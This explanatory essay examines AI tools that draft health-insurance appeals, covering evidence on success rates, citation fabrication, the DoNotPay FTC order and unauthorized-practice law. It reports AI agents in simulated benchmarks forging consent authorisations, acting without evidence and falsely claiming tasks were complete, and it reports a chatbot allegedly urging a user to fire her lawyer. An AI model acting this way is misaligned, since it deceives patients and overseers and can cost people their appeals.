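Many patients may never look for a specialised tool. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT to decode medical bills and appeal denials. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) counts 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, but that total includes messages about comparing plans and prices, and one conversation can contain many messages. If one message in a hundred came from a different person writing an appeal, that would still be at least 16,000 people a week, compared with about 4,000 people in total who had used the specialised tool Claimable by April 2026.

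OpenAI describes Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease, whose insurer had refused a treatment his clinician recommended. Kaplan asked ChatGPT to find studies, trials and case reports and to write a literature review with citations. The review supported an appeal he won through arbitration. Kaplan knew what kind of evidence to ask for, whereas a specialised tool asks for it without prompting. OpenAI says answers are more reliable when the user supplies the relevant plan documents and medical instructions. A patient who pastes in only the denial letter is likely to get a more generic appeal.

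### The success rates that vendors claim

Claimable's stated success rate has varied. Claimable (2024) announced at its launch that 80% of its pilot appeals had succeeded. International Business Times UK's *Claimable* reported more than 85%, over hundreds of appeals. Bokhari gave 75% in WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*, and Bean reports about three in four for the 4,000 users. For Counterforce, CareYaya's *ABC News WTVD Spotlights Counterforce Health* gives 70% across thousands of denials. Counterforce's co-founder, Neal Shah, also runs CareYaya. In 2024, Karau told Weissmann that there was not yet much information on whether the appeals worked.

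Even if all of these figures are accurate, they don't show how much the tools help, because that depends on how the same patients would have done without them. Claimable's launch announcement called 80% "1.6x more than average", which implies an average of 50%. The tool would look even better compared with marketplace plans, where a third of appeals succeed, but it would appear to add nothing compared with Medicare Advantage, where 80.7% do. Shah himself told the HealthWell Foundation that up to 75% of appealed denials get approved. Taken at face value, that would make Counterforce's 70% no better than appealing without it.

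Success rates also vary widely within each type of insurance. In one set of commercial claims, *Variation in medical claim denials* found that insurers overturned 46.4% of denials for professional services, such as a doctor's fees, and 72.8% for hospital stays. Among the New York insurers named in ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*, the share of denials overturned on external appeal ranged from 43.1% at Anthem Blue Cross Blue Shield to 85% at Centers Plan for Healthy Living. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* found that appeals over GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, had persistently low success rates at Medicare's independent review stage from 2020 to 2025. A tool that handled many GLP-1 appeals could therefore have a low success rate even if it helped the people appealing.

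Claimable's users are not a random sample either. They have conditions that the company chose to support, and most have decided that their case is worth paying $50 for. Many may have a doctor who backs the treatment, which would help them with or without the software. But some may come to Claimable only after losing an appeal of their own, and those cases are probably harder to win.

Two details of how results are counted could change the figures substantially. First, some users never report what happened. If 600 of 1,000 users reported a result and 450 of them had won, a company could truthfully advertise a 75% success rate among known results. If the other 400 had all lost, the real rate would be 45%. Second, Shah advises patients to keep appealing, and repeated attempts raise the success rate per patient. Someone with a 40% chance at each of three independent attempts has a 78% chance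 of winning at least once. The true increase would be smaller because attempts on the same case are not independent.

### What a real test would measure

Most 2026 research on AI-written appeals and authorization requests evaluates the letters rather than the insurers' decisions. Examples include *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) and *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures*, a pilot by McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues (2026). *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) comes closer to testing an advocate, but its evaluation is not fully independent because all three authors are affiliated with the company Baba. It turns 47 real patient-advocacy cases into simulations in which an AI system has to find out who is responsible, get the patient's consent, contact clinics and insurers, and submit forms. Software checks each action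 against the permissions and evidence the system has at that point.

Across 14 models and 1,974 runs, the systems reached the required outcome 47% of the time, but only 34% of the time without breaking a rule. Claude Opus 5 had the best outcome rate, 81.6%, and stayed within the rules in 52.5% of its runs. Most of the permission failures involved the patient's consent. In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter through Ohio Medicaid, the state's public insurance for people on low incomes. In all 16 runs that reached the outcome, the system put a false authorisation on a consent form. These failures are a good reason for caution about systems that file by themselves, since a patient who reviews a draft can object before it is sent.

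The systems had more trouble finding the right steps than carrying them out. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a route the researchers had already checked, the share of fully valid runs rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. A specialised tool with a fixed procedure might therefore do better than a general system that has to work out whom to call. But the simulations involved no real insurers and did not compare the systems with human advocates.

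A study of software for clinics, *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience*, did have a comparison group. Insurers denied 2.6% of 2,403 radiation oncology requests that doctors submitted through an automated platform, compared with 7.6% of 4,148 earlier requests. The software prepared initial requests rather than patients' appeals, and other changes over time could also have contributed to the difference. In New York, the overturn rate rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, according to Healthcare Dive, so a service that launched during those years could have seen its results improve even if it had no effect.

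A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Researchers could recruit people soon after a denial, before they decide whether to appeal, and give half of them an AI advocate and the other half a printed guide like the Patient Advocate Foundation's. They would then check the insurers' written decisions to compare what share of each group, including people who never appealed, got the denial reversed within, say, six months.

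Counting everyone matters because a tool can help more people even as the win rate falls. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people with the guide appeal and half of them win, for 10 reversals. With the AI advocate, 50 appeal and 40% win, for 20 reversals. The win rate drops by ten percentage points, but twice as many people get their care or their money. A second trial, limited to people who had already decided to appeal, could show whether people win more often with the AI's letters than with their own.

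The first trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 reversals per 100 people, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 10 to 13 would take nearly 1,800 in each group, or about 3,600 in all, which is fewer people than had used Claimable by April 2026.

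## Errors in AI-drafted appeals

The argument's third premise is that an AI advocate competently supplies what appellants lack. A competent appeal states true facts, cites real sources, answers the reason the insurer gave, and gets the codes and deadlines right. A competent advocate also tells people when an appeal is not worth filing. Language models are much better at some of these tasks than others. Their best-known failure is fabrication, in which a model invents a fact, study or legal case and presents it as real.

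### Facts and sources

The DENIED-AI pilot by McCarthy and colleagues had four models write appeal letters for one simulated case, in which an insurer had refused to pay for a radiology procedure. Claude 3.5, Nova Pro and Llama-3.1-70B ran offline, while ChatGPT-4o ran online. The researchers tested prompts with instructions alone, with added example letters, and with added reference documents. Four interventional radiologists then scored the letters without knowing which model or method had produced them.

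The radiologists gave the letters an average of 3.9 out of 5 for content and 4.3 for grammar and structure, and in 71% of their responses they put the editing time at under ten minutes. But they flagged fabrications in 16 of 48 assessments. The letters contained 44 references, and the offline models fabricated 80% of theirs, compared with 29% for ChatGPT-4o.

The radiologists flagged fabrications more often in ChatGPT-4o's letters (58% of assessments) than in the offline models' letters (25%), even though the offline models fabricated references more often. ChatGPT-4o may have invented more clinical details. The radiologists may also have overlooked many of the fake references, which look real until someone searches for them.

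The radiologists also disagreed about which letters were good. Their agreement was −0.18 for content and −0.085 for grammar, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With one case and so little agreement, the average scores are weak evidence of quality. The reference counts are more reliable because whether a study exists is a matter of fact, but they describe models from 2024.

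In *Large Language Models to Help Appeal Denied Radiotherapy Services* (2024), Kiser, Waters and colleagues had versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write appeals for 20 simulated patients. Three radiation oncologists found the standard models' letters clear and sensibly argued, with no invented patient history. But every model was poor at citing real, relevant literature, including a version of GPT-4 that could search the web. GPT-3.5 invented more information after the researchers trained it further on 53 letters by oncologists.

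ChatGPT-5 did much better in *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, which covers 29 requests for kidney drugs. Twenty-seven of the letters (93.1%) cited appropriate sources, and only one contained a false statement. That letter cited a trial of vadadustat, which treats anaemia, to support a drug for lowering phosphate. Another cited data on lumasiran to support a different drug, nedosiran. Both the trial and the data are real, so checking that the sources existed would not have caught either error.

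Newer models still invent references when they answer without searching the web. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi asked three models for 300 references on neurological intensive care, with web search turned off and instructions not to fabricate anything (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026). The models invented 28.3% of the references outright (8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4). A chatbot that searches the web should do better, but a patient may not notice whether it searched.

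### Answering the insurer's reason

An appeal can be accurate without addressing the case. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a Washington state judge describes a document that she believes a chatbot wrote. It stated the law correctly, but none of that law was relevant.

*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* tested the relevance of letters written for 45 invented patients, each of whom faced a particular obstacle to approval. The researchers withheld the insurer's criteria, so the models had to work out what the insurer would want to know. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored above 97% overall. But in the 16 cases that involved step therapy, GPT-4o fully addressed the requirement only eight times, compared with 14 for Gemini and 15 for Claude. In a case about injections for knee arthritis, all three models listed the patient's earlier treatments,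 but none explained that those treatments met the insurer's conditions.

Someone appealing a denial has an advantage over these models because the denial letter should give a reason. But if the only reason given is that the treatment is not medically necessary, the advocate still has to guess the criteria or request them.

The same letters were weak on administrative detail. GPT-4o never included a billing code, and the other two models included one in about half of their letters. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated how long the approval should last, in 27% of its letters. The prompt asked for a complete letter but didn't list these items. The gaps probably matter less in an appeal, because the patient can copy the claim number and the name of the service from the denial. Ordinary software can also calculate a deadline from the date on the denial letter, so a specialised tool should get this right.

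### Why tidy cases flatter the models

The prompts in that study contained the diagnosis code, the dose requested, and every earlier treatment with its dose, duration and result. The models mainly had to select and arrange these facts. The researchers found no clinical fabrications in the 135 letters, although they checked only five in detail by hand. They expect more errors when records are incomplete and a model has to supply the missing facts.

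Diagnosis codes in AI-drafted appeals seem to be more accurate when the prompt supplies them. With the code in the prompt, the models reproduced it almost perfectly. In the nephrology study, ChatGPT-5 had to choose the codes itself and got them right in 79.3% of letters. Its most common mistake was to put patients in stage 3b of chronic kidney disease when their test results showed the milder stage 3a, which an insurer could easily take for exaggeration. The two studies used different models and diseases, so the comparison is only rough.

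Real patients rarely have such complete information. Someone might remember that a drug failed but not the dose or the year. A good advocate would ask the patient or request the record instead of filling in a plausible detail. Letters based on complete case summaries can't show whether a model would do this.

The simulations by Vasudevan and colleagues are more realistic in this respect because the AI system has to find the facts itself. Most of the models came out in 2026. Of the 921 runs that reached the required outcome, 126 (14%) included an action or message that the system lacked evidence for. Most often, the system had acted before getting the evidence it needed.

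In 717 runs, the system's final report clearly claimed that the work was complete, and 32% of those claims were false. The rate was 12% for Claude Opus 5 and 70% for the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A patient who believed a false report that an appeal had been sent could miss the deadline. A fax receipt or a reference number from the insurer would be better evidence than the system's report.

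Performance on such tasks is improving quickly. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) gave models extra written procedures for simulated healthcare administration. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 40% of the 25 prior authorization tasks, while the newer Opus 5 passed 72%. Each model attempted each task only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large. Results for models from 2024 are a poor guide to what a patient could use now, though even Opus 5 failed more than a quarter of the tasks.

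### Knowing when not to appeal

Most of the denied prior authorization requests in the federal inspectors' sample did not meet Medicare's coverage rules. A good advocate would tell many of those patients that they will probably lose, or that they should wait to file until they have a missing document. The studies of letter quality did not test whether models can give this advice, because they had the models write a letter in every case.

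*Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) presents a collection of legal and medical texts for research on insurance appeals. It treats predicting whether an appeal deserves to succeed as a separate task from drafting it. The paper proposes such predictions mainly to help regulators sort their caseloads, but they could also help patients, both those with hopeless cases and those who wrongly assume theirs are hopeless.

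Bad advice can do more harm than wasting a letter. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes a lawsuit in which an insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without authorisation. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim that she had already settled. This is one side's account, but the danger is plausible because a tool that helps with whatever the user asks for next may never advise them to stop.

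### Invented cases in court

Court decisions are the best public record of what happens when people file AI drafts without checking them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI fabrications, 1,264 of them from 2026. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) analysed a database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. On 12 October 2026, the database contained 2,184 cases worldwide, including 1,492 from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587.

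These counts do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many people filed accurate AI drafts or how many fake citations went unnoticed. The database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material. Even so, the problem is not fading. According to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), the database recorded 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025.

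Better models have not reliably reduced the error rate either. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT, each the default free version when it was current. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or its name and reference belonged to different cases. The fabrication rate fell from around 25% for early versions to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

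Even the lower rates add up over a long document. If each citation independently has a 6.57% chance of being fake, a document with ten citations has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.9343¹⁰) of containing at least one fake. At 1.23%, the chance is about 12%. Liu and colleagues also found that newer versions cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which are harder to check.

Self-represented litigants usually receive only a warning. Most of those in Charlotin's entries for mid to late January 2026 paid nothing, though one had to pay $500 and a Texas federal court recommended permanently dismissing another's case. Bloomberg Government reported that US courts had fined at least 24 self-represented litigants by March 2026. In Canada, Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 284 decisions by early November and says that 77% of the proceedings examined ended with a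 warning or no recorded sanction.

Besides money, a litigant can lose the chance to make an argument. Antonio Miller, a US service member without a lawyer, sued Colorado's Department of Revenue over its attempts to collect tax connected to his restaurant. A magistrate judge recommended dismissing his claims, and Miller filed objections. National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies* reports that in September 2026 the district judge found citations in them that looked like AI fabrications. She struck the objections containing the errors and refused to let Miller file corrected ones. Some of the citations were to real cases that Miller had misdescribed, in one instance giving the opposite of the actual ruling.

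An insurer's reviewer who finds a fake study cited in an internal appeal may stop trusting the rest of the letter, including the parts that are true. If the dispute later reaches court under ERISA, the judge will often read the same file, including the fake citation. The insurer cannot fine the patient for citing a fake study, and nobody seems to keep a public count of how often this happens.

### The people least able to check

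The less someone knows about law or medicine, the more they gain from an AI draft and the less able they are to find its mistakes. The law does little to reduce this verification problem. In New York, everyone who signs a court filing takes on duties for its contents, whether or not they have a lawyer. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that where a judge adopts the state's model rule on AI, self-represented litigants must review and certify AI-assisted work just as lawyers do. The paper found no research on whether these litigants can judge the quality of AI-written legal text.

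Patients can check some parts of an appeal better than anyone else, such as which drugs they took and why they stopped. They can also search PubMed, a free index of medical research, to see whether a study exists. Testing only a reference's link could mislead them, because three of the invented references in Seifi and Seyfi's test had working identifiers. Judging whether a study supports the letter's claim is much harder than confirming that it exists.

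Legal sources are harder to check in the United States than in Canada. Free collections of US court decisions have gaps, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one Canadian tribunal said that confirming a case exists takes only "a simple search". But free access doesn't help people who don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, and self-represented people account for 83% of the Canadian decisions that Droit-inc describes.

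### Software checks and a doctor's signature

Software could check the sources in a draft. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and gave AI models search tools to find them. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.8, raised far fewer false alarms (24% of its warnings) but caught only 63% of the errors. Most of the models caught more than 80% of citations to nonexistent cases, but none reliably caught wrong page numbers.

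Some of the false alarms arose because a real case was missing from the free database, and weaker models tended to treat its absence as proof that it was invented. Half of the excerpts contained a planted error, so an even larger share of the warnings would be false in drafts with fewer errors.

Insurance appeals are easier to check because much of their evidence comes from medical journals, which free indexes cover well. A tool could drop every reference it failed to find, and an appeal with four confirmed studies would lose little by leaving out a fifth. This rule would probably have removed most of the invented references in the DENIED-AI letters, but it would not have caught the vadadustat trial, which is real.

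A kidney specialist could have caught the error, and the nephrology study concludes that clinicians must verify such letters before use. The patient's own doctor might also notice a wrong dose or a missing treatment. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* projects that a doctor would take 5 to 10 minutes to review a draft, compared with 20 to 30 minutes to write a letter. But a doctor is unlikely to look up every reference in that time, so the doctor's signature is more reassuring if software has already checked the sources. Most doctors also cannot vouch for the terms of the insurance plan.

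Requiring a doctor's signature would leave out patients whose doctor is too busy or unwilling to help, and those patients may need an AI advocate most. They could choose a tool more carefully if vendors published how often its letters contained errors. But vendors do not always test their tools' performance. The Federal Trade Commission alleged, for example, that DoNotPay had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer.

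## DoNotPay and the claim to replace a lawyer

DoNotPay began in 2015 as a chatbot that helped people fight traffic tickets. Tickets suit software because the fines are usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer and the same few defences recur. Its founder, Joshua Browder, had expanded the service well beyond ticket appeals to other legal problems by the time the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought its case. A subscription typically cost $36 every two months, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

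### The advertising and the complaint

DoNotPay called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) lists some of what the company claimed to offer, including "ironclad" demand letters, contracts and complaints for small claims court. The company's website also carried a quotation comparing the robot's abilities to those of human lawyers. It credited the quotation to the Los Angeles Times, but a high-school student had written it in an opinion piece on a blog that the newspaper hosted for young people.

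In September 2024 the FTC charged DoNotPay with deceiving its customers. The complaint alleged that the company had never tested whether its documents and advice were as good as a lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of that material. The software used ChatGPT, among other technologies, and the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not trained any of them on a comprehensive collection of laws and court decisions.

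The FTC brought two further charges over claims it considered false or misleading. DoNotPay had offered to check a small business's website for legal violations using only an email address, and had advertised some features as part of its general membership when they were not.

DoNotPay replied that the complaint concerned a few hundred customers out of millions, and services it had dropped long before. If so, the software at issue was several years old, and the case is weak evidence about what AI can do now for people appealing decisions.

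### What the case settled

The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 in January 2025 to approve the final order, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*. It required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a lawyer or any other professional unless it has the evidence to prove it. The order runs for 20 years.

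DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court ruled on the quality of its documents. The central charge was that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim that its service worked like a lawyer, which could be true even if the service's letters were excellent.

The order does not stop DoNotPay from drafting appeals either. Two advocacy groups wanted the FTC to also require measures such as warnings about inaccurate legal advice and independent audits. The FTC (2025) refused, saying the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint, which was overstating what the service could do. DoNotPay can therefore keep selling untested legal software as long as it does not mislead people about it.

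The commissioners were careful not to discourage cheaper legal help. Melissa Holyoak, joined by the chair, Lina Khan, wrote that the settlement did not mean consumers should use expensive professionals. Andrew Ferguson added that the FTC does not enforce state licensing laws. He doubted that aggressive enforcement of "lawyers' monopoly on legal services" would help the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or one that did less but was honestly advertised.

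The order binds only DoNotPay, but it rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive practices by businesses in general. A vendor that advertises an 80% success rate for insurance appeals needs evidence for that number, even if it doesn't call its product a lawyer.

### What would count as evidence now

Under the order, DoNotPay would need evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must gather and evaluate it objectively, using methods that the profession accepts as reliable. There is no standard examination for AI advocates, so a vendor would have to design and defend its own test.

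A vendor could give the same denial letters, plans and medical records to its software and to lawyers who handle insurance appeals, and have other lawyers grade the appeal letters blind. But expert graders may disagree about what a good letter is, as the radiologists did in the DENIED-AI pilot. A more convincing test would be to assign real appellants at random to the software or a lawyer and compare how many win.

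Showing that the software is as good as a lawyer takes many cases, because a real difference can go undetected in a small sample. With 100 appeals in each group and about half succeeding, the lawyers could win 13 percentage points more often without the difference being statistically significant. If the two are equally good and win half the time, the vendor would need about 1,570 appeals in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the software is at most five points worse. Ruling out a gap of more than ten points would take about 390 in each group.

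Even a successful trial would support only a claim about the kind of appeal it tested. The order treats applying the law to a customer's situation and helping them avoid complications as separate parts of working like a lawyer, and a drafting test covers little of the second. A newer model can also make more citation errors than the last one, so the vendor would have to repeat at least some of the testing whenever it changed models.

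Most vendors don't need to claim that their tools can replace a lawyer. A patient deciding whether to spend $50 on an appeal cares little whether the tool is as good as a lawyer who would never have taken the case.

### Information and advice

The FTC's case concerned DoNotPay's advertising claims. State rules against the unauthorized practice of law also restrict the legal work an unlicensed person or company may do, even if its advertising is honest.

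These rules have always had two purposes: protecting clients and protecting lawyers from competition. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, explaining that the licensing law protected people from the mistakes of "pretenders" (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). Later in the century, corporations began to compete with lawyers by doing legal work without them, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services. People still argue over which purpose the rules mainly serve.

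The usual distinction is between general information and advice about a particular person's case. Anyone may publish a guide explaining that a patient who appeals a step therapy denial should show that the cheaper drugs failed. Someone who reads that patient's denial letter and tells them which of their treatments to cite and which term of the plan to rely on is arguably giving legal advice. An AI advocate is useful because it gives this kind of specific help. Helping someone fill in a form can also count as practising law. One New York court found that a paralegal had practised law by using "independent judgment" to help a client do this without a lawyer's supervision.

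Who may represent an appellant depends on where the appeal is. In court, people can represent themselves, but otherwise they generally need a lawyer. Some agencies admit representatives who are not lawyers, most notably in social security and immigration cases (Hickey 2026, *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law*). For internal insurance appeals, the federal rules on employer plans let patients authorise a representative and do not require that person to be a lawyer.

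All of this assumes a representative who can sign a form and answer for what they file. In practice, an AI advocate assists either the patient, who signs the appeal, or a company the patient has authorised. That may not solve the licensing problem, because New York's definition of legal practice includes advice to particular clients, even when no court is involved.

### Upsolve and the one-page form

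The most closely watched challenge to these rules came from Upsolve, a non-profit that wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to help New Yorkers respond to debt-collection lawsuits. The state provides a one-page tick-box form, but some of the boxes refer to doctrines such as laches (roughly, that the creditor waited unfairly long to sue). The Second Circuit's *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025) notes that in 70 to 90% of these cases the defendant never appears and loses by default, although many of the claims have no merit.

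Upsolve sued in January 2022, arguing that the ban on such advice violated its freedom of speech, and won a preliminary injunction that May. In September 2025 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction. The court agreed that New York was regulating speech, but held that because the rules do not depend on the message, the state had to meet only an intermediate standard, which requires the rules to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

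Judge Lewis Kaplan applied that standard in March 2026 and dismissed the case. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), Kaplan accepts that Upsolve could put its whole training guide online, including the advice on when to raise each defence. But he says its volunteers cannot advise a specific person about their case, because people are most likely to rely on individual advice and so to be harmed if it is wrong.

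On 30 March, the Supreme Court declined to review the earlier ruling, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026) reports. Upsolve's case is now back at the Second Circuit. Kaplan ruled without any evidence about whether the advice would harm anyone, and Shapiro argues in *Amicus Brief* that the First Amendment requires such evidence.

If Kaplan's reasoning stands, it poses a difficulty for AI advocates. A chatbot that uses the training guide to tell a user which boxes to tick does what the volunteers are not allowed to do, and users may rely on it just as heavily.

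Another appeals court could rule differently. In July 2026 two North Carolina paralegals asked the Fourth Circuit to revive a similar challenge, according to Law360's *Paralegals Take NC Legal Advice Law Challenge To 4th Circ* (2026). They argue that, under the recent Supreme Court decision *Chiles v. Salazar*, the state must meet the much harder test of strict scrutiny.

South Carolina's Supreme Court allowed a comparable programme in 2024 without deciding any question of free speech. The state's branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, trains volunteers to advise tenants facing eviction. The court approved this for three years because lawyers supervise the volunteers and periodically review their work, and because the NAACP agreed to share data on the programme. An AI vendor could offer similar safeguards by having lawyers check a sample of drafts and by publishing its results.

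### States that have loosened the rules

Utah went further and set up a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test services that would otherwise break the rules on legal practice or lawyers' ethics. Those services could include an AI advocate, but a preliminary report from Utah Courts (2026) finds that few participants used advanced AI for core legal decisions without a lawyer involved. The report calls the lessons useful but limited.

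Arizona was the first state to end the ban on non-lawyers owning law firms, according to AI Standard of Care's *Regulatory Sandbox*. The change could bring outside money into legal technology, but it does not by itself allow software to give legal advice.

Colorado's rule on the practice of law expressly covers any "website, application, software, bot, or other technology" that interactively provides legal services, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado Supreme Court committee votes to explore role of AI* (2024). But the office that enforces the rule has adopted a policy of giving low priority to cases against developers of legal-help tools, ABA Journal's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics* reports. The policy helps developers for now, though the office could change it more easily than a legislature could change a statute.

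Texas has such a statute, which exempts legal software that clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. Utah Courts' *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe proposals in Tennessee and New York for a similar narrow exemption. To keep its protection, a vendor would have to disclaim the ability to replace a lawyer, which DoNotPay advertised.

### New York's chatbot bill

New York legislators have also considered the opposite approach in Senate Bill S7263. The original version would have made chatbot operators liable for any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it, and let users sue for damages. Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, defended the bill by comparison with someone who poses as a doctor and gives advice that makes a patient ill.

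That comparison fits a chatbot that pretends to have a licence. But the original text did not require pretence, as Bloomberg Law's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* pointed out, so it could have applied to a tool that called itself software on every page. In Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that any source of information can lead to bad outcomes and that nobody would remove law books from libraries for that reason.

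The amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), is much narrower. It would prohibit operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious professional, even if they tell users that they are talking to a machine. The attorney general would enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An appeal tool that never poses as a lawyer or doctor would probably be safe, but a product sold as a "robot lawyer" might not be. The bill has been with the Senate Rules Committee since 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). Virginia legislators shelved a bill similar to the original, according to Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026).

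### An insurer sues over a claimant's filings

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over an attempt to reopen a settled disability claim, may show how far the existing rules reach. Graciela Dela Torre settled with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and gave up any further claims. A year later, her lawyer told her the case could not be reopened. According to the complaint, as described in National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026), she uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and ChatGPT in effect said yes. She fired her lawyers, and a court refused to reopen the case. Nippon Life says ChatGPT helped with at least 44 filings, one of which cited an invented case.

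Nippon Life wants $10.3 million and an end to ChatGPT's legal services, according to The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance’s U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026). It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. Oddly, as Kalish points out, Nippon Life relies on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals rather than the 1917 ban on corporations practising law.

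In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argues that users who misuse ChatGPT are responsible, and that ChatGPT, which predicts words, cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon Life's claims require. Nippon Life replies that it is suing OpenAI, which trained ChatGPT and is responsible for it. The case was still pending in October 2026.

OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT advances access to justice, although in October 2025 it had prohibited people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice or for drafting court documents, The Japan News reports. A prohibition in the terms of use does little for users if the chatbot still answers their questions.

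A lawsuit's effect on suppliers also depends on who is suing. Nippon Life was Dela Torre's opponent, and the loss it claims is largely the cost of fighting her. If insurers could recover such costs from suppliers, suppliers would be safest if they stopped helping with appeals, even good ones. A claim by the user would instead give the supplier a reason to get the advice right. One DoNotPay customer brought such a claim in 2023 over documents he said were partly unusable, and the company settled on undisclosed terms. When an Illinois law firm sued DoNotPay for unauthorized practice of law, the court dismissed the case because the firm had not shown it was harmed.

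### Bad advice or no advice

People often use AI tools for legal problems as "their only recourse", according to the National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing unauthorized practice of law regulations to embrace technology*. Where that is true, the case against banning them is strong. A New Yorker who ignores a debt lawsuit will usually lose it, so even mediocre advice on which box to tick is unlikely to leave them worse off. Most internal insurance appeals are similar. If a patient who was denied a scan loses a weak appeal, they are back where they started, although a missed deadline or an invented study could hurt them later in court.

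According to the insurer, Dela Torre, by contrast, already had a lawyer, correct advice and a signed settlement, and ChatGPT persuaded her not to rely on them. The library comparison does not fit her case, because ChatGPT, unlike a law book, can agree with a user that their lawyer is deceiving them.

Someone who could never afford a lawyer loses little by believing that the software is as good as one, but someone who could hire a lawyer may decide not to. This difference is a good reason to regulate claims that software is as good as a lawyer more strictly than the help it provides. A rule against unsupported claims protects the second person and leaves the tool available to the first, while a ban on individual advice takes it away from both.

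But an advertising rule would not have helped Dela Torre, since the complaint, as reported, does not depend on OpenAI having advertised ChatGPT as a lawyer. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the design was at fault, and that OpenAI should have built the system to refuse once a request crosses from information into advice. For insurance appeals, that would remove most of what makes an AI advocate useful. A narrower limit seems more promising. The tool would draft ordinary appeals but stop and refer the user to a person when it detects a signed release, a pending lawsuit or a lawyer already on the case.

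## Whether better drafting changes the decision

An AI advocate could lawfully write accurate appeals without changing any decisions. The argument for advocates therefore also depends on premise 5, that reviewers respond to the merits an advocate points out.

An advocate can add relevant facts that the reviewer did not have, build a better legal or medical argument from facts already in the file, or present the same facts and argument more clearly and professionally. A change in outcome that comes from presentation alone is a presentation effect. The distinction matters in practice because better writing cannot replace missing evidence, such as a scan. It also matters morally because few people think an insurer should pay a claim because the appeal is well written.

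### Facts and arguments

Sometimes filing an appeal matters far more than what it says. NaviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of the nursing facility requests that the HHS Office of Inspector General examined for June 2024. When patients or providers appealed NaviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97% of them. Better letters could have raised that success rate by at most three percentage points.

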